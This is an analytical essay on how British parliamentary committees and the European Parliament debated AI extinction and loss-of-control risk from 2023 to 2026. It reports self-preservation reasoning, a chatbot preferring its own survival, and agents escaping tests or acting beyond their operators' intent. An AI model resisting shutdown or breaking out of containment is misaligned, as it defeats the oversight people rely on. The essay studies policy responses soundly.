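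Aaron Bell had noticed the words "catastrophic" and "existential risk" in the written evidence and asked how realistic the danger was. He compared it to the fear that the particle accelerator at CERN would end the universe, a comparison that Omaar would put to the US Senate in December. Cohen answered that both fears look reasonable at first glance, but when academics look closer, only the fear about AI remains. This doesn't prove that the fear about AI is justified, but it explains why one false alarm is little evidence that another is false.

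Bell also doubted that regulation could work, because it would have to be global and nobody would be bound to obey it. Cohen asked him to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that actually killed everyone who might want it. If every country understood what the button did, none would race to press it, but governments disagree about what it does.

Osborne called the bleak scenario "realistic" and thought advanced AI could be as dangerous to people as people had been to the dodo. He told MPs that current AI was "very far from human-level intelligence", so his warning didn't depend on the danger being close. Cohen gave a small chance of "something like this" within five years, by January 2028, and some chance that it would take more than 60 years. He supported his caution with the story of Rutherford and Szilard. Six months later, Blumenthal read the same story to the Senate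 from Russell's statement.

Katherine Fletcher wanted regulators to make an AI system understand that it depended on people for its electricity. Cohen doubted that anyone could write such a rule. His own argument also makes the idea look risky, because he had just said that an advanced system would begin to worry about power failures once it saw them as a threat to its goals. At the end of the session, Fletcher suggested to Manish Patel, the head of a healthcare AI company, that planning systems should be similarly programmed to know that people could switch them off. A system that knows this has a reason to resist being switched off, which is how Bengio thought people might lose control.

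Together, Cohen and Osborne gave nearly all of the loss-of-control version of the five-step argument. They left open only how soon the danger would arrive. They had about an hour, while Bengio, who spoke for five minutes that July, left out his version of the mechanism.

### From the session to the committee's reports

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, chaired by Greg Clark, published its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence*, on 31 August 2023. The report lists twelve challenges for policymakers, with "the Existential challenge" last. The committee wrote that "some people think" AI is a major threat to human life, and that "if that is a possibility", governance should protect national security.

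In *The governance of artificial intelligence*, the committee accurately quoted Cohen's analogy of a button on Mars, including the words "killed everyone". It left out his answer to Crouch, along with his comparisons to a dog and a bear and his explanation of why a machine might do this. A reader of the report alone would learn that an Oxford researcher thought extinction possible, but not why. The committee also omitted his proposal to ban certain algorithms.

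The committee's report softened Osborne's warning. He had called the bleak scenario realistic, but the committee wrote that he "believed that such predictions could come to pass". The preceding sentence in the report refers to warnings that researchers and developers made in May 2023, which Osborne can't have been commenting on because he gave his evidence in January. The committee also overstated his hope that countries could "perhaps" govern AI as they govern nuclear weapons, writing that the nuclear framework "offered a template".

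A committee report can also mix testimony with material that members had no chance to question. Of the people quoted on existential risk, only Osborne and Cohen are quoted from oral evidence to this inquiry. Ian Hogarth's warning about "God-like AI" came from the *Financial Times*, and Clifford's warning that AI might be able to "kill many humans, not all humans" within two years came from an interview reported in *The Times*. The quotations from both sceptics, Joelle Pineau of Meta and the journalist Will Douglas Heaven, came from *MIT Technology Review* newsletters. The footnotes identify these sources, but the running text often doesn't.

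The committee did not choose between the two sides. It noted that the government's policy paper had called existential risks "high impact but low probability", and it asked ministers to address all twelve challenges. Computer Weekly's report on the January session, *MPs warned of AI arms race to the bottom*, led instead with Osborne's charge that technology companies were abandoning safeguards to keep up with competitors.

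The government replied on 16 November 2023, about two weeks later than the two-month convention allows (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee). The final report followed on 28 May 2024, during the general election campaign (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2024). A new government of a different party replied to that report on 10 January 2025 (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee), so the reply is poor evidence of how the ministers who had followed the inquiry would have answered.

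Clark's 2024 comments on the final report, which Wired-Gov published, focused on testing. He said regulators would need "a bigger emphasis on testing the outputs" because models are black boxes. He also wanted the next government to name developers who did not submit their models for safety testing before release. His remark about outputs concerned bias, which testing suits well. But Cohen had told Clark's committee in its first session that, for a truly catastrophic danger, "running it through a bunch of tests is not going to help much". If Cohen was right, the testing Clark emphasised would have done little about that danger.

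### The Lords inquiry into large language models

The House of Lords inquiry gave more weight to near-term risks. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for the first session, on 12 September 2023, lists Hogarth, by then chair of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, alongside Neil Lawrence of Cambridge, Jean Innes of the Alan Turing Institute and Ben Brooks of Stability AI. Later witnesses included Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face and John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems, on 8 November (Communications and Digital Committee).

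In the UK Parliament transcript, the computer scientist Phil Blunsom told peers that existential risk means the extinction of humanity, and that people generally use "limited risk" for anything less. He said some scenarios assume an intelligence beyond ours that could use its advantage "to bring about our demise". He was describing other people's arguments, so he should not be counted as a witness who predicted extinction. His two categories are also awkward, because an attack that killed a million people would count as a limited risk.

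The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee judged catastrophic and existential risk separately in *Large language models and generative AI*, published on 2 February 2024. The peers thought a catastrophe on the scale of thousands of British deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage was unlikely within three years, but would not rule it out. They gave existential risk a "non-zero likelihood", and judged that it almost certainly would not materialise within three years and very probably not within ten.

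Those are clearer forecasts than most witnesses gave in Washington. The three-year forecast runs to February 2027, and no AI catastrophe of that size had happened by early December 2026, so the committee will very probably be right about it. That tells us little about the ten-year forecast, which runs to 2034. The claim of a non-zero likelihood is almost impossible to refute, since it covers one chance in a billion as well as one in three.

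Based on their estimates, the peers told the government that it had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and should do more about opportunities and near-term risks (SCL, *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs*, 2024). But when the Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, nearly ten months later, Lord Strasburger quoted its finding on existential risk and said he was "deeply worried" about the "breakneck pace" of development (Parallel Parliament). He could accept the committee's probability and still disagree with it about how much to do.

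Viscount Camrose, then the AI minister, gave evidence to the inquiry on 28 November 2023 (Communications and Digital Committee). In January 2026, when he was in opposition, he questioned Baroness Lloyd about superintelligence. British ministers sit in Parliament, so researchers can often compare what a minister said as a witness with what they later asked.

### Superintelligence reaches the chambers

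From late 2025, members themselves raised loss of control in debates. Iqbal Mohamed said in a Commons debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025 that "we cannot move forward with progress at any cost" (Parallel Parliament (2025)). On 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked about a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, that autonomous AI systems "may evade human oversight and control" (Parallel Parliament). According to Westminster Brief, Fairfax named extinction as one of the risks and feared there might be only five years to act.

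| Date and setting | What members raised | The government's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2025, written answer | AGI and superintelligence | Lloyd: the possibility "must be taken seriously" |
| 26 January 2026, Lords question | Superintelligent AI | Lloyd: people still debate what it is and whether anyone can achieve it |
| 29 January 2026, Lords debate | Lord Hunt: an international moratorium | Lloyd: began with AI's "transformative potential" for the UK |
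| 3 February 2026, Lords question | Baroness Berger: when it will arrive | Lord Leong: some experts say AI could surpass people by 2030 |
| 16 July 2026, Lords question | Legislation on AI | A bill to make regulation support growth |
| September 2026, letter from over 70 MPs and peers | A ban on superintelligence | Not the right approach |

Lloyd's December answer in *Artificial Intelligence* (Lloyd, 2025) also named "the potential for loss of control presented by autonomous systems" as a subject for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. In January she told peers that the institute was tracking abilities that would "test the limits of human control". By then the government officially accepted that the danger was worth studying, so its dispute with Hunt was over what to do about it.

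A claim can lose its hedge as soon as another speaker repeats it. Lord Leong said that "some experts believe" AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament). The next speaker thanked him for saying that people expected superintelligence within "the next couple of years" (Westminster Brief), which cut the timeline from four years to two and presented the view of some experts as a general expectation. The Westminster Brief copy omits names, but this speaker was very probably Berger, because the member who asked the question normally speaks next.

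During the moratorium debate, one peer also cited a December report by the government's own institute on a possible "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems" as a worst case (Westminster Brief). A warning from the institute is harder for a minister to dismiss than one from a company head. In the same debate, Hunt thanked ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, for its support (Parallel Parliament). His acknowledgement is useful because if several members use the same phrase, they may have got it from the same briefing.

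### The inquiry of autumn 2026

The Hugging Face breach also changed the questions asked in Parliament. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). Three days later Narayan told Parliament that agents had acted "beyond what their operators intended" in incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute (Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026)). He added that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. That is roughly a tenfold increase by May 2026, when the institute published the figure.

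The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published some of its likely questions three weeks before its hearing, in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). It asked whether companies would accept compulsory reports of deception, unauthorised replication and "evidence that human control may be failing". The questions are good evidence of what the committee already took seriously, because no witness had yet spoken.

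The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) gives the official witness list for the hearing on 13 October. Kokotajlo, Aengus Lynch, Steven Adler and Geoffrey Irving appeared at two o'clock, representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta at three, and the AI Security Institute and senior officials at four. The committee put the first panel's evidence to the companies immediately, so researchers can compare each charge with a company's answer from the same afternoon. Hawley's hearing two weeks earlier had no company witness.

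Kokotajlo gave evidence in both Washington and London, and MPs gave him longer than the five minutes he had in Washington. Any claim he left out there for lack of time should therefore appear in his London evidence. Press accounts aren't enough to check this. Koopman (2026), in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*, reported a former OpenAI researcher's evidence that an Anthropic employee had considered a 5 per cent chance of AI plotting against humanity. That estimate is second-hand. It also refers to plotting rather than extinction, so it isn't comparable with the estimates above 10 per cent that Hawley quoted to Altman.

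Liam Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed its report, *Guardrails for growth*, on 10 November 2026 and published it on 18 November, 36 days after the hearing. The report identifies ten gaps in British law and policy, including weak controls on training and containment inside companies, no requirement to report incidents and no power to stop a deployment. The weak controls would have mattered at OpenAI, whose agents broke out during a test.

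The committee cited answers between questions 6 and 23 for its statement that frontier AI "is advancing faster than our ability to manage its risks". The inquiry had opened on 13 October, so these answers very probably came from the first panel, the four people most critical of the companies. A reader who wants to test the statement can check whether the companies disputed it an hour later. The government's reply is due by 18 January 2027 under the usual convention.

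Prime Minister Andy Burnham discussed AI risk on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of other committees. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he said that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Self (2026) reported in *Burnham* that he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Rishi Sunak had appeared before the same committee in July 2023, and Clark's interim report quoted his remarks about giving people the skills to cope with large changes in society.

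Burnham wants an international agreement in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Yet in September his government rejected the ban on superintelligence that the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). The two positions are compatible if someone learns how to control a superintelligent system. But the AI Security Institute found no reliable proof that present safety methods would work on more powerful models. Until such proof exists, a strict rule that people must keep control would forbid much of what Sobel wanted to ban.

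### Questions in London and Washington

Crouch and Bell each asked the two Oxford witnesses ten numbered questions in January 2023, nearly all about advanced AI and how to regulate it. These counts aren't directly comparable with the lines of questioning coded for the Senate, because British clerks number many short follow-ups separately. But the two legislatures clearly asked different kinds of questions. MPs asked how likely the danger was, why nobody could switch the system off and whether any law could work. In May 2023 senators mostly asked about licences and agencies, and none asked Altman how a catastrophe would happen. The MPs also asked about bias, policing and the health service, but not about elections, which worried senators a good deal.

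In the January session, no MP mentioned China and two witnesses mentioned it once each. Osborne spoke of an arms race between the United States and China, and Katherine Holden of the trade association techUK named China among the countries ahead of Britain in AI investment. Bell raised a doubt about global regulation that a US senator would probably have raised about China, but he did not name a rival.

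One peer said on 4 June 2026, "The US fears falling behind China; the UK fears impeding growth" (Parallel Parliament), and added that Britain points to Europe as a warning. Researchers looking for arguments used to block safety rules in Britain may therefore find it useful to search for "growth" and "innovation" as well as "China". The government's reply to the July question about AI legislation, for example, referred to a regulatory environment that "drives the growth we need" (Westminster Brief).

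China appears in later British sessions, usually as one of two foreign powers. On 14 April 2026 the chair of the Business and Trade Committee opened by calling the United States and China "the two dominant players", then described Britain's strengths in research and AI safety. In November, Byrne's committee warned that open-weight models from China were "difficult to control once released". This counts as support for safety rules, because the committee would have no reason to worry about harmless models. The committee also noted that British law did not reach most of the leading developers, American as well as Chinese, and called for evidence on a global convention.

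## Finding catastrophic risk in the European Parliament's AI Act debates

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful AI models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and its preamble lists problems of human control among these risks. Yet the members of the European Parliament (MEPs) who passed it hardly discussed such problems in the chamber, so the debates alone give a misleading picture of what the law covers. In the June 2023 debate, 55 MEPs spoke and five mentioned extinction or loss of control. In the March 2024 debate, held the day before the final vote, 28 spoke and none mentioned extinction.

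### Where to look

Parliament publishes a verbatim report of each plenary debate, with a link to the video. The page for 13 June 2023, the European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2023), has French headings but prints each speech in its original language. Switching the page to English changes only the headings. English pages keep some French abbreviations, such as "PPE" for the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in Parliament.

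Page titles vary by language too. The record of the 14 June vote, for example, is also online in Slovenian as the European Parliament's *Akt o umetni inteligenci* (2023), although both rapporteurs (the MEPs who steered the bill) spoke English that day. Searching for the procedure number, 2021/0106(COD), is safer. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), the minutes of the vote, lists the debates and votes on the bill under that number.

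Outside experts speak at committee hearings. Parliament streams the hearings and publishes their programmes and minutes, but it doesn't normally produce a verbatim report, so the video is usually the only full record of what an expert said. The programme helps you find the right hour of video.

The final bargaining left no public recording. Once Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each have a position, their negotiators meet the European Commission in private "trilogues". Eunews (2024) reports that the last main trilogue on the AI Act, in December 2023, took 36 hours, while Agence Europe's *European Parliament welcomes progress represented by agreement on legislation on artificial intelligence* (2024) gives 37. Thierry Breton, the commissioner who took part, told MEPs it took 38. By comparison, the June 2023 debate had lasted about an hour and a half when Barbara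 Thaler, one of the last speakers, complained that she had heard many arguments that mainly spread fear.

Petar Vitanov, a negotiator for the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), told the chamber in March 2024 that EU procedures were "too opaque" and blamed the Council. He said MEPs' own meetings were "public and well documented". That was accurate for committees and plenary debates but not for the trilogues, where he and his colleagues settled the text.

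### Very short speeches in fifteen languages

MEPs usually speak for a minute or two. In the March 2024 debate, printed in the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2024), the chair set aside five minutes for unscheduled speeches and took five speakers. Seán Kelly waited through the whole debate and spoke only to complain about this limit.

Barry Andrews, an Irish liberal, spoke in one of these unscheduled turns in June 2023. In about 170 words he covered facial recognition, medicine, Geoffrey Hinton's warning about AI, nuclear weapons and what the law should regulate. Members can raise a blue card to interrupt with a short question, but only one did so in that debate, and he asked about facial recognition. What an MEP left out of such a short speech is very weak evidence of what they believed.

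The 55 speakers in June used 15 languages, and only 14 gave their main speech in English. Interpreters translate as the member speaks, and because few interpreters know every language, they sometimes work from another interpreter's version. Parliament states in a notice on its video that only the original speech or a revised written translation is authentic, so a quotation should start from the original words.

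Translation into English can change how a remark about AI risk sounds. Brando Benifei, one of the two rapporteurs, said in Italian that the law dealt with risks that already exist, "non quelli futuribili". "Futuribili" can mean things that may happen in the future, but a hurried interpreter could easily choose "futuristic", which suggests science fiction. Juan Fernando López Aguilar said in Spanish that AI "nos va a acechar" (will stalk us or lie in wait for us) for the rest of our lives. In English this could sound like a warning about a hostile machine, but he went on to discuss predictive policing and biometric recognition, so he probably meant surveillance, or that AI would always be around.

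An English keyword search misses relevant speeches in these debates. In the June record, "extinction" appears only in a French speech by Philippe Olivier, who accused the Greens of dreaming of it. Benifei referred to human extinction in Italian ("estinzione"), and Alexandra Geese did so in German ("Aussterben").

The verbatim report can also contain mistakes. It quotes Miapetra Kumpula-Natri, a Finnish MEP speaking English, as saying that "now we hear police globally that do something". She very likely said "pleas", which could be checked against the video. Members' written statements, which nobody delivered aloud, appear below the debate. One under the debate of Tuesday 12 March 2024 describes Wednesday's vote in the past tense.

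### The letter of April 2023 and the first votes

The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021 (Madiega, 2023, *Parliament's negotiating position on the artificial intelligence act*). The proposal would regulate uses of AI according to their risk, with strict rules for areas such as hiring and bans on a few practices. Christina Montgomery of IBM recommended a similar approach to the US Senate two years later. The proposal barely addressed the possibility that a model could be dangerous in itself.

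Twelve MEPs working on the AI Act published an open letter, *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), in response to the call for a six-month pause in AI development. They shared some of that call's concerns but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements". They promised rules "specifically tailored to foundation models", asked for a world summit, and urged companies to "maintain control over the evolution" of the AI they were building. A Reuters report in The Hindu, *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI* (2023), dates the letter to Monday 17 April 2023.

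Three signatories came from the EPP, three from the Greens, and two each from S&D, the liberal group Renew and the conservative ECR. They included both rapporteurs, so the letter is better evidence of what the drafters wanted than any speech in the chamber. It shows that they took the need to control powerful AI seriously, but it doesn't mention extinction or explain how people might lose control.

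On 11 May 2023 two committees adopted the text by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*. The text would require developers of foundation models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. It would also require suitable levels of several qualities in their models, including "corrigibility". In AI safety research, a corrigible system lets people correct it or switch it off. The word can also just mean that errors are fixable, so it only hints at influence from that research.

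Parliament approved the position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*. Before the vote, the other rapporteur, Dragoş Tudorache, reminded members of the committee vote "three weeks ago", but it had been nearly five weeks, which is a reason to take dates from the official record rather than speeches.

### Coding the two plenary debates

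The table counts MEPs who mentioned extinction, an existential threat, a catastrophe or people losing control of AI, whether or not they took the danger seriously. It leaves out commissioners, written statements and Kelly's complaint.

| Group | Speakers, June 2023 | Mentioned it | Speakers, March 2024 | Mentioned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPP (centre-right) | 16 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| S&D (centre-left) | 7 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
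| Renew (liberal) | 10 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Greens | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| ECR (conservative) | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| ID (far right) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The Left | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| No group | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 55 | 5 | 28 | 2 |

That is 9 per cent of speakers in June and 7 per cent in March, though both March entries depend on a generous reading. The five speakers in June came from different political families, so the subject wasn't confined to the left or the right, but nobody from the largest group raised it.

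Benifei brought up extinction to set it aside. He said the big technology companies themselves often raised alarms about "algoritmi senzienti", or sentient algorithms. But the dangers that Bengio and Russell described to the US Senate a month later didn't require a machine to be conscious. Benifei had signed the April letter, so he evidently thought powerful models needed rules of their own.

Geese, a German Green, said half of all AI researchers in a 2022 survey had put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10 per cent, and asked who would board a plane with such a chance of crashing. She very probably meant a survey by the research group AI Impacts. Only about one in six of the researchers contacted replied, so "half of all researchers" is too strong. The rest of her speech was about disinformation and democracy.

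Andrews relayed Hinton's view that AI is an existential threat, then pointed out that people had built nuclear weapons and committed genocide without AI. He concluded that the law should focus on "the intended use of the technology and not on the technology itself". But a system that escapes its makers' control is doing something nobody intended, so a law focused on intended use would not cover much of what Hinton feared.

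Elżbieta Kruk, a Polish conservative, gave the fullest warning. She said nobody could fully control the new "digital minds", not even their creators, and ended by saying, in translation, that "we cannot risk losing control of our civilisation". Both phrases closely follow the open letter calling for a pause, which asked whether we should risk losing that control. She praised the AI Act for banning social scoring and some biometric identification, but those bans would do nothing to stop a system that nobody could control. Only Francesca Donato, who belonged to no political group, noticed this mismatch. She mentioned the same letter and said that a doubt remained about AI developing out of control even with the new rules.

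Three other speeches are borderline. Alessandro Panza spoke of AI's "enormous destructive potential", again in translation. Milan Uhrík described a chatbot that said it would choose its own survival over a person's. Olivier gave a forecast that machines would be a billion times as intelligent as all human brains by 2045, but worried mainly that Europe was falling behind. Counting all three would raise the June total to eight, or 15 per cent.

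Twenty-eight of the 55 speakers talked about biometrics, facial recognition or mass surveillance, or about letting the police use such technology. In March, 14 of 28 did. In each debate, more than half the speakers raised innovation or competitiveness, and more than half raised rights, privacy or discrimination. Another coder would get slightly different totals, but would still find that far more speakers raised surveillance than catastrophe.

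The vote explains much of this. The EPP had tabled amendments to allow live facial recognition in some cases, such as finding missing children or stopping a terrorist attack, and members argued about these because doing so might change the result. On foundation models, Tudorache reported "overwhelming consensus among all political groups". All twelve signatories of the April letter spoke in June, and apart from Benifei's dismissal, none mentioned extinction or loss of control. They had little need to argue for something their colleagues had already accepted. But this can't be the whole explanation, because half the speakers in March still talked about surveillance after the text was settled.

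Nine MEPs mentioned China in June, and six of them argued for strict rules by using it as an example of the surveillance that Europe should reject. "That's what China does, not us," said Tudorache. US senators, by contrast, often presented China as a reason to avoid strict rules. Javier Zarzalejos of the EPP, who wanted the police exceptions, complained that colleagues kept using China to silence the debate.

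### Von der Leyen's speech and the November dispute

The clearest statement about extinction in the chamber came outside both debates, in Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's State of the Union speech on 13 September 2023. She read out the public statement, signed by Amodei, Bengio and Russell, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. She then called for a global framework and an expert panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change.

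The head of the Commission had far more speaking time than an MEP, and she was setting out a programme rather than defending amendments. Her speech is good evidence that she was willing to be associated with the warning, but not that MEPs agreed with it. Nobody repeated the warning when MEPs debated the final law six months later.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy nearly removed the binding rules for foundation models. In a joint paper, they proposed that developers should follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties, and that the law should regulate uses of AI. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which were building foundation models, had made similar arguments. The governments' case had some merit, since a European company with a few dozen staff might struggle with duties that Google could easily meet, and a model does most of its harm through some particular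 use.

Parliament's negotiators insisted on binding duties. Under the compromise of December 2023, all developers of general-purpose models, the term that replaced "foundation models", would have to meet transparency rules, but only developers of the most powerful models would have safety duties.

Because the negotiations were held in private, the public has to rely on leaked papers, press reports and what the negotiators said later. Benifei told MEPs in March that Parliament had held firm on the safety of the most powerful models. Breton said the rules for large models were "une initiative du Parlement européen". Breton's account deserves slightly more weight because he was crediting another institution, though he also had reason to be polite the day before a vote.

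### The March 2024 debate

Tudorache came closest to the catastrophic-risk argument in March. He said that an AI more intelligent than people would open up infinite possibilities but raise "ethical, moral, and yes, even existential questions". He described artificial general intelligence as "something we need to prepare for" and called the Act a first answer. In the report's five-step scheme, he stated that more capable AI was coming but left listeners to infer the danger. He may have used "existential" to mean a threat to humanity's existence, or only deep questions about its place in the world.

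Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, called the Act an attempt to "control the future developments before they control us". He may have meant that machines could take control, but people say much the same of markets and social media. A strict coder would exclude both men's remarks, so the total for March would be zero.

Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to its official summary of the adopted text, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The law covers hundreds of subjects, so a vote for it is almost no evidence of a member's view on any one of them, including loss of control.

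### Systemic risk in the final law

The adopted text, also published as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or could harm health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on the model. This definition covers much more than catastrophic risk, since a popular model that spreads illegal content could qualify without endangering anyone's life.

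The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, one chip would take almost 800 years to reach the threshold, and 10,000 such chips would take about a month. Developers can argue that their model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

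The EU adopted the computing threshold that Altman in 2023 had called the easiest option, and kept some of the capability test he preferred. Computing power is easy to measure before anyone has tested a model, but it is only a rough guide to danger because a better training method could produce a dangerous model with fewer calculations.

Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act doesn't require a licence before release, so it is less strict than the rules Altman requested in 2023.

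The AI Act mentions loss of control in its recitals, the numbered paragraphs that explain a law's purpose. Recital 110 says international work has drawn attention to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It also lists chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It says more about how AI could escape control than all 83 speeches in the two debates. Recitals help courts and officials interpret the law but impose no duties on their own.

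### Why the law went further than the speeches

One way to test the rival explanations is to find the earliest text in which each idea appears.

Committee drafting explains the duties on foundation models, which the drafters promised in April 2023 and which were in the text of 11 May, a month before the plenary debate. But committee drafting doesn't explain the wording on control. The phrase about "alignment with human intent" matches the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU agreed at the AI safety summit on 1 November 2023. The passage on models that copy themselves is nearly identical to one in a code of conduct that the G7 had published two days earlier. A similar list was already in the voluntary commitments that seven American AI companies made to the White House on 21 July, four days before Amodei told senators he wanted tests for autonomous replication.

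So the most alarming language in the law very probably came through diplomacy, from a list that AI companies had accepted. This fits the expert-advice explanation, since the list uses the concepts of AI safety researchers and company laboratories. It also fits the timing, because negotiators reached their deal behind closed doors five weeks after the summit. Their working papers, which set out each institution's text in columns beside the compromise, could further strengthen this account, because the first draft containing the language would show who added it.

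The drafters also acknowledged the influence of events. They wrote in their April letter that the arrival of powerful AI had "prompted us to pause and reflect on our work", and Tudorache told MEPs in June that generative AI had taken him "by surprise and by storm". ChatGPT made the subject urgent, but national governments had been negotiating provisions on general-purpose AI for months before its release. They included those provisions in their own position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out.

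Lobbying was the explanation MEPs favoured most. Vitanov called the Act one of the most lobbied pieces of legislation, and Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens spoke of "an unprecedented lobby against rules". Brussels Signal's *Digital enforcer Breton takes a bow as European Parliament approves AI Act* (2024) reported that Breton posted "Democracy one, Lobby zero" after the vote. The winners of a vote have a reason to exaggerate their opponents' strength. Van Sparrentak also said she had wanted compulsory testing for all large language models "instead of only the largest ones". Lobbying against the rules would help explain why the duties apply to so few models, but it would hardly explain why the duties exist.

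Others lobbied for stricter rules. Amnesty International's *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (2023), an open letter from several organisations, reached the rapporteurs just before the trilogue of 24 October. It covered police, migration and national security, which were also the main subjects of the debates. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter calling for a pause, had also pressed for rules on general-purpose AI. Its influence would be easier to judge from MEPs' published lists of meetings than from their speeches.

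The evidence therefore favours a combined explanation in which MEPs drafted the duties, ChatGPT made them urgent, and the language on control came from international texts. The plenary debates contributed very little, which is normal for a law that committees and negotiators have already settled.

### Frontier models in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that they must always assess, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Yoshua Bengio, who had warned the US Senate about rogue AI two years earlier, helped lead the drafting.

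Von der Leyen told Parliament on 16 September 2026 that the EU would bring AI laboratories together to discuss how public authorities could help them "pace the frontier", according to *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026). Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) led with the same proposal. She had quoted other people's warning and asked for a framework in 2023, but was now proposing to help companies slow down, although the meeting would not bind anyone.

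MEPs debated global AI governance on 22 October 2026, a few weeks after the September hearing in Washington on rogue agents. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reported that several MEPs compared AI's potential risks to those of nuclear weapons. In 2023 Andrews had mentioned nuclear weapons to make the opposite point, that people could do terrible things without AI. Like Hawley's reference to the atom bomb in 2023, the MEPs' comparison doesn't specify which danger the speaker has in mind. Soares also doesn't give an exact count, so comparing this debate with those of 2023 and 2024 would require coding its verbatim report by the same rule.

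According to Soares, Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP, told the October debate that the EU had to start talking to those it disagreed with, including China. Bengio had also treated China as a possible partner in 2023. Members agreed much less about rules within the EU. The Commission defended its withdrawal of a proposed AI liability directive, which some MEPs wanted back. In Washington, Hawley was meanwhile making liability his main answer to rogue AI agents.

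Henna Virkkunen has spoken about the Act both as an MEP and as the commissioner responsible for it. In June 2023 she discussed AI in hiring, education and bank loans, and supported the police exceptions for facial recognition. *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that on 9 October 2026 she said the Act was adequate for dealing with rogue agents. She had not mentioned such agents in 2023, but she had only a short, unscheduled speaking turn. Her 2026 statement is better evidence of the Commission's position than of whether the Act will work, because her job is to enforce it.

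The agent incidents of 2026 will test that claim. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission might open formal investigations that month, with possible fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Some argue that the Act's research exemption covers incidents that happened during tests.

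In the March 2024 debate, Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative who had signed the April 2023 letter on very powerful AI, listed the exemption among the priorities his group had secured, calling it "wyłączenie dla fazy badań i rozwoju", an exclusion for the research and development phase. Nobody in the chamber asked him what would happen if a system caused harm before it reached the market. The Act says the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission may soon have to decide whether that includes an agent that was supposed to stay inside a closed test but broke into a real company.
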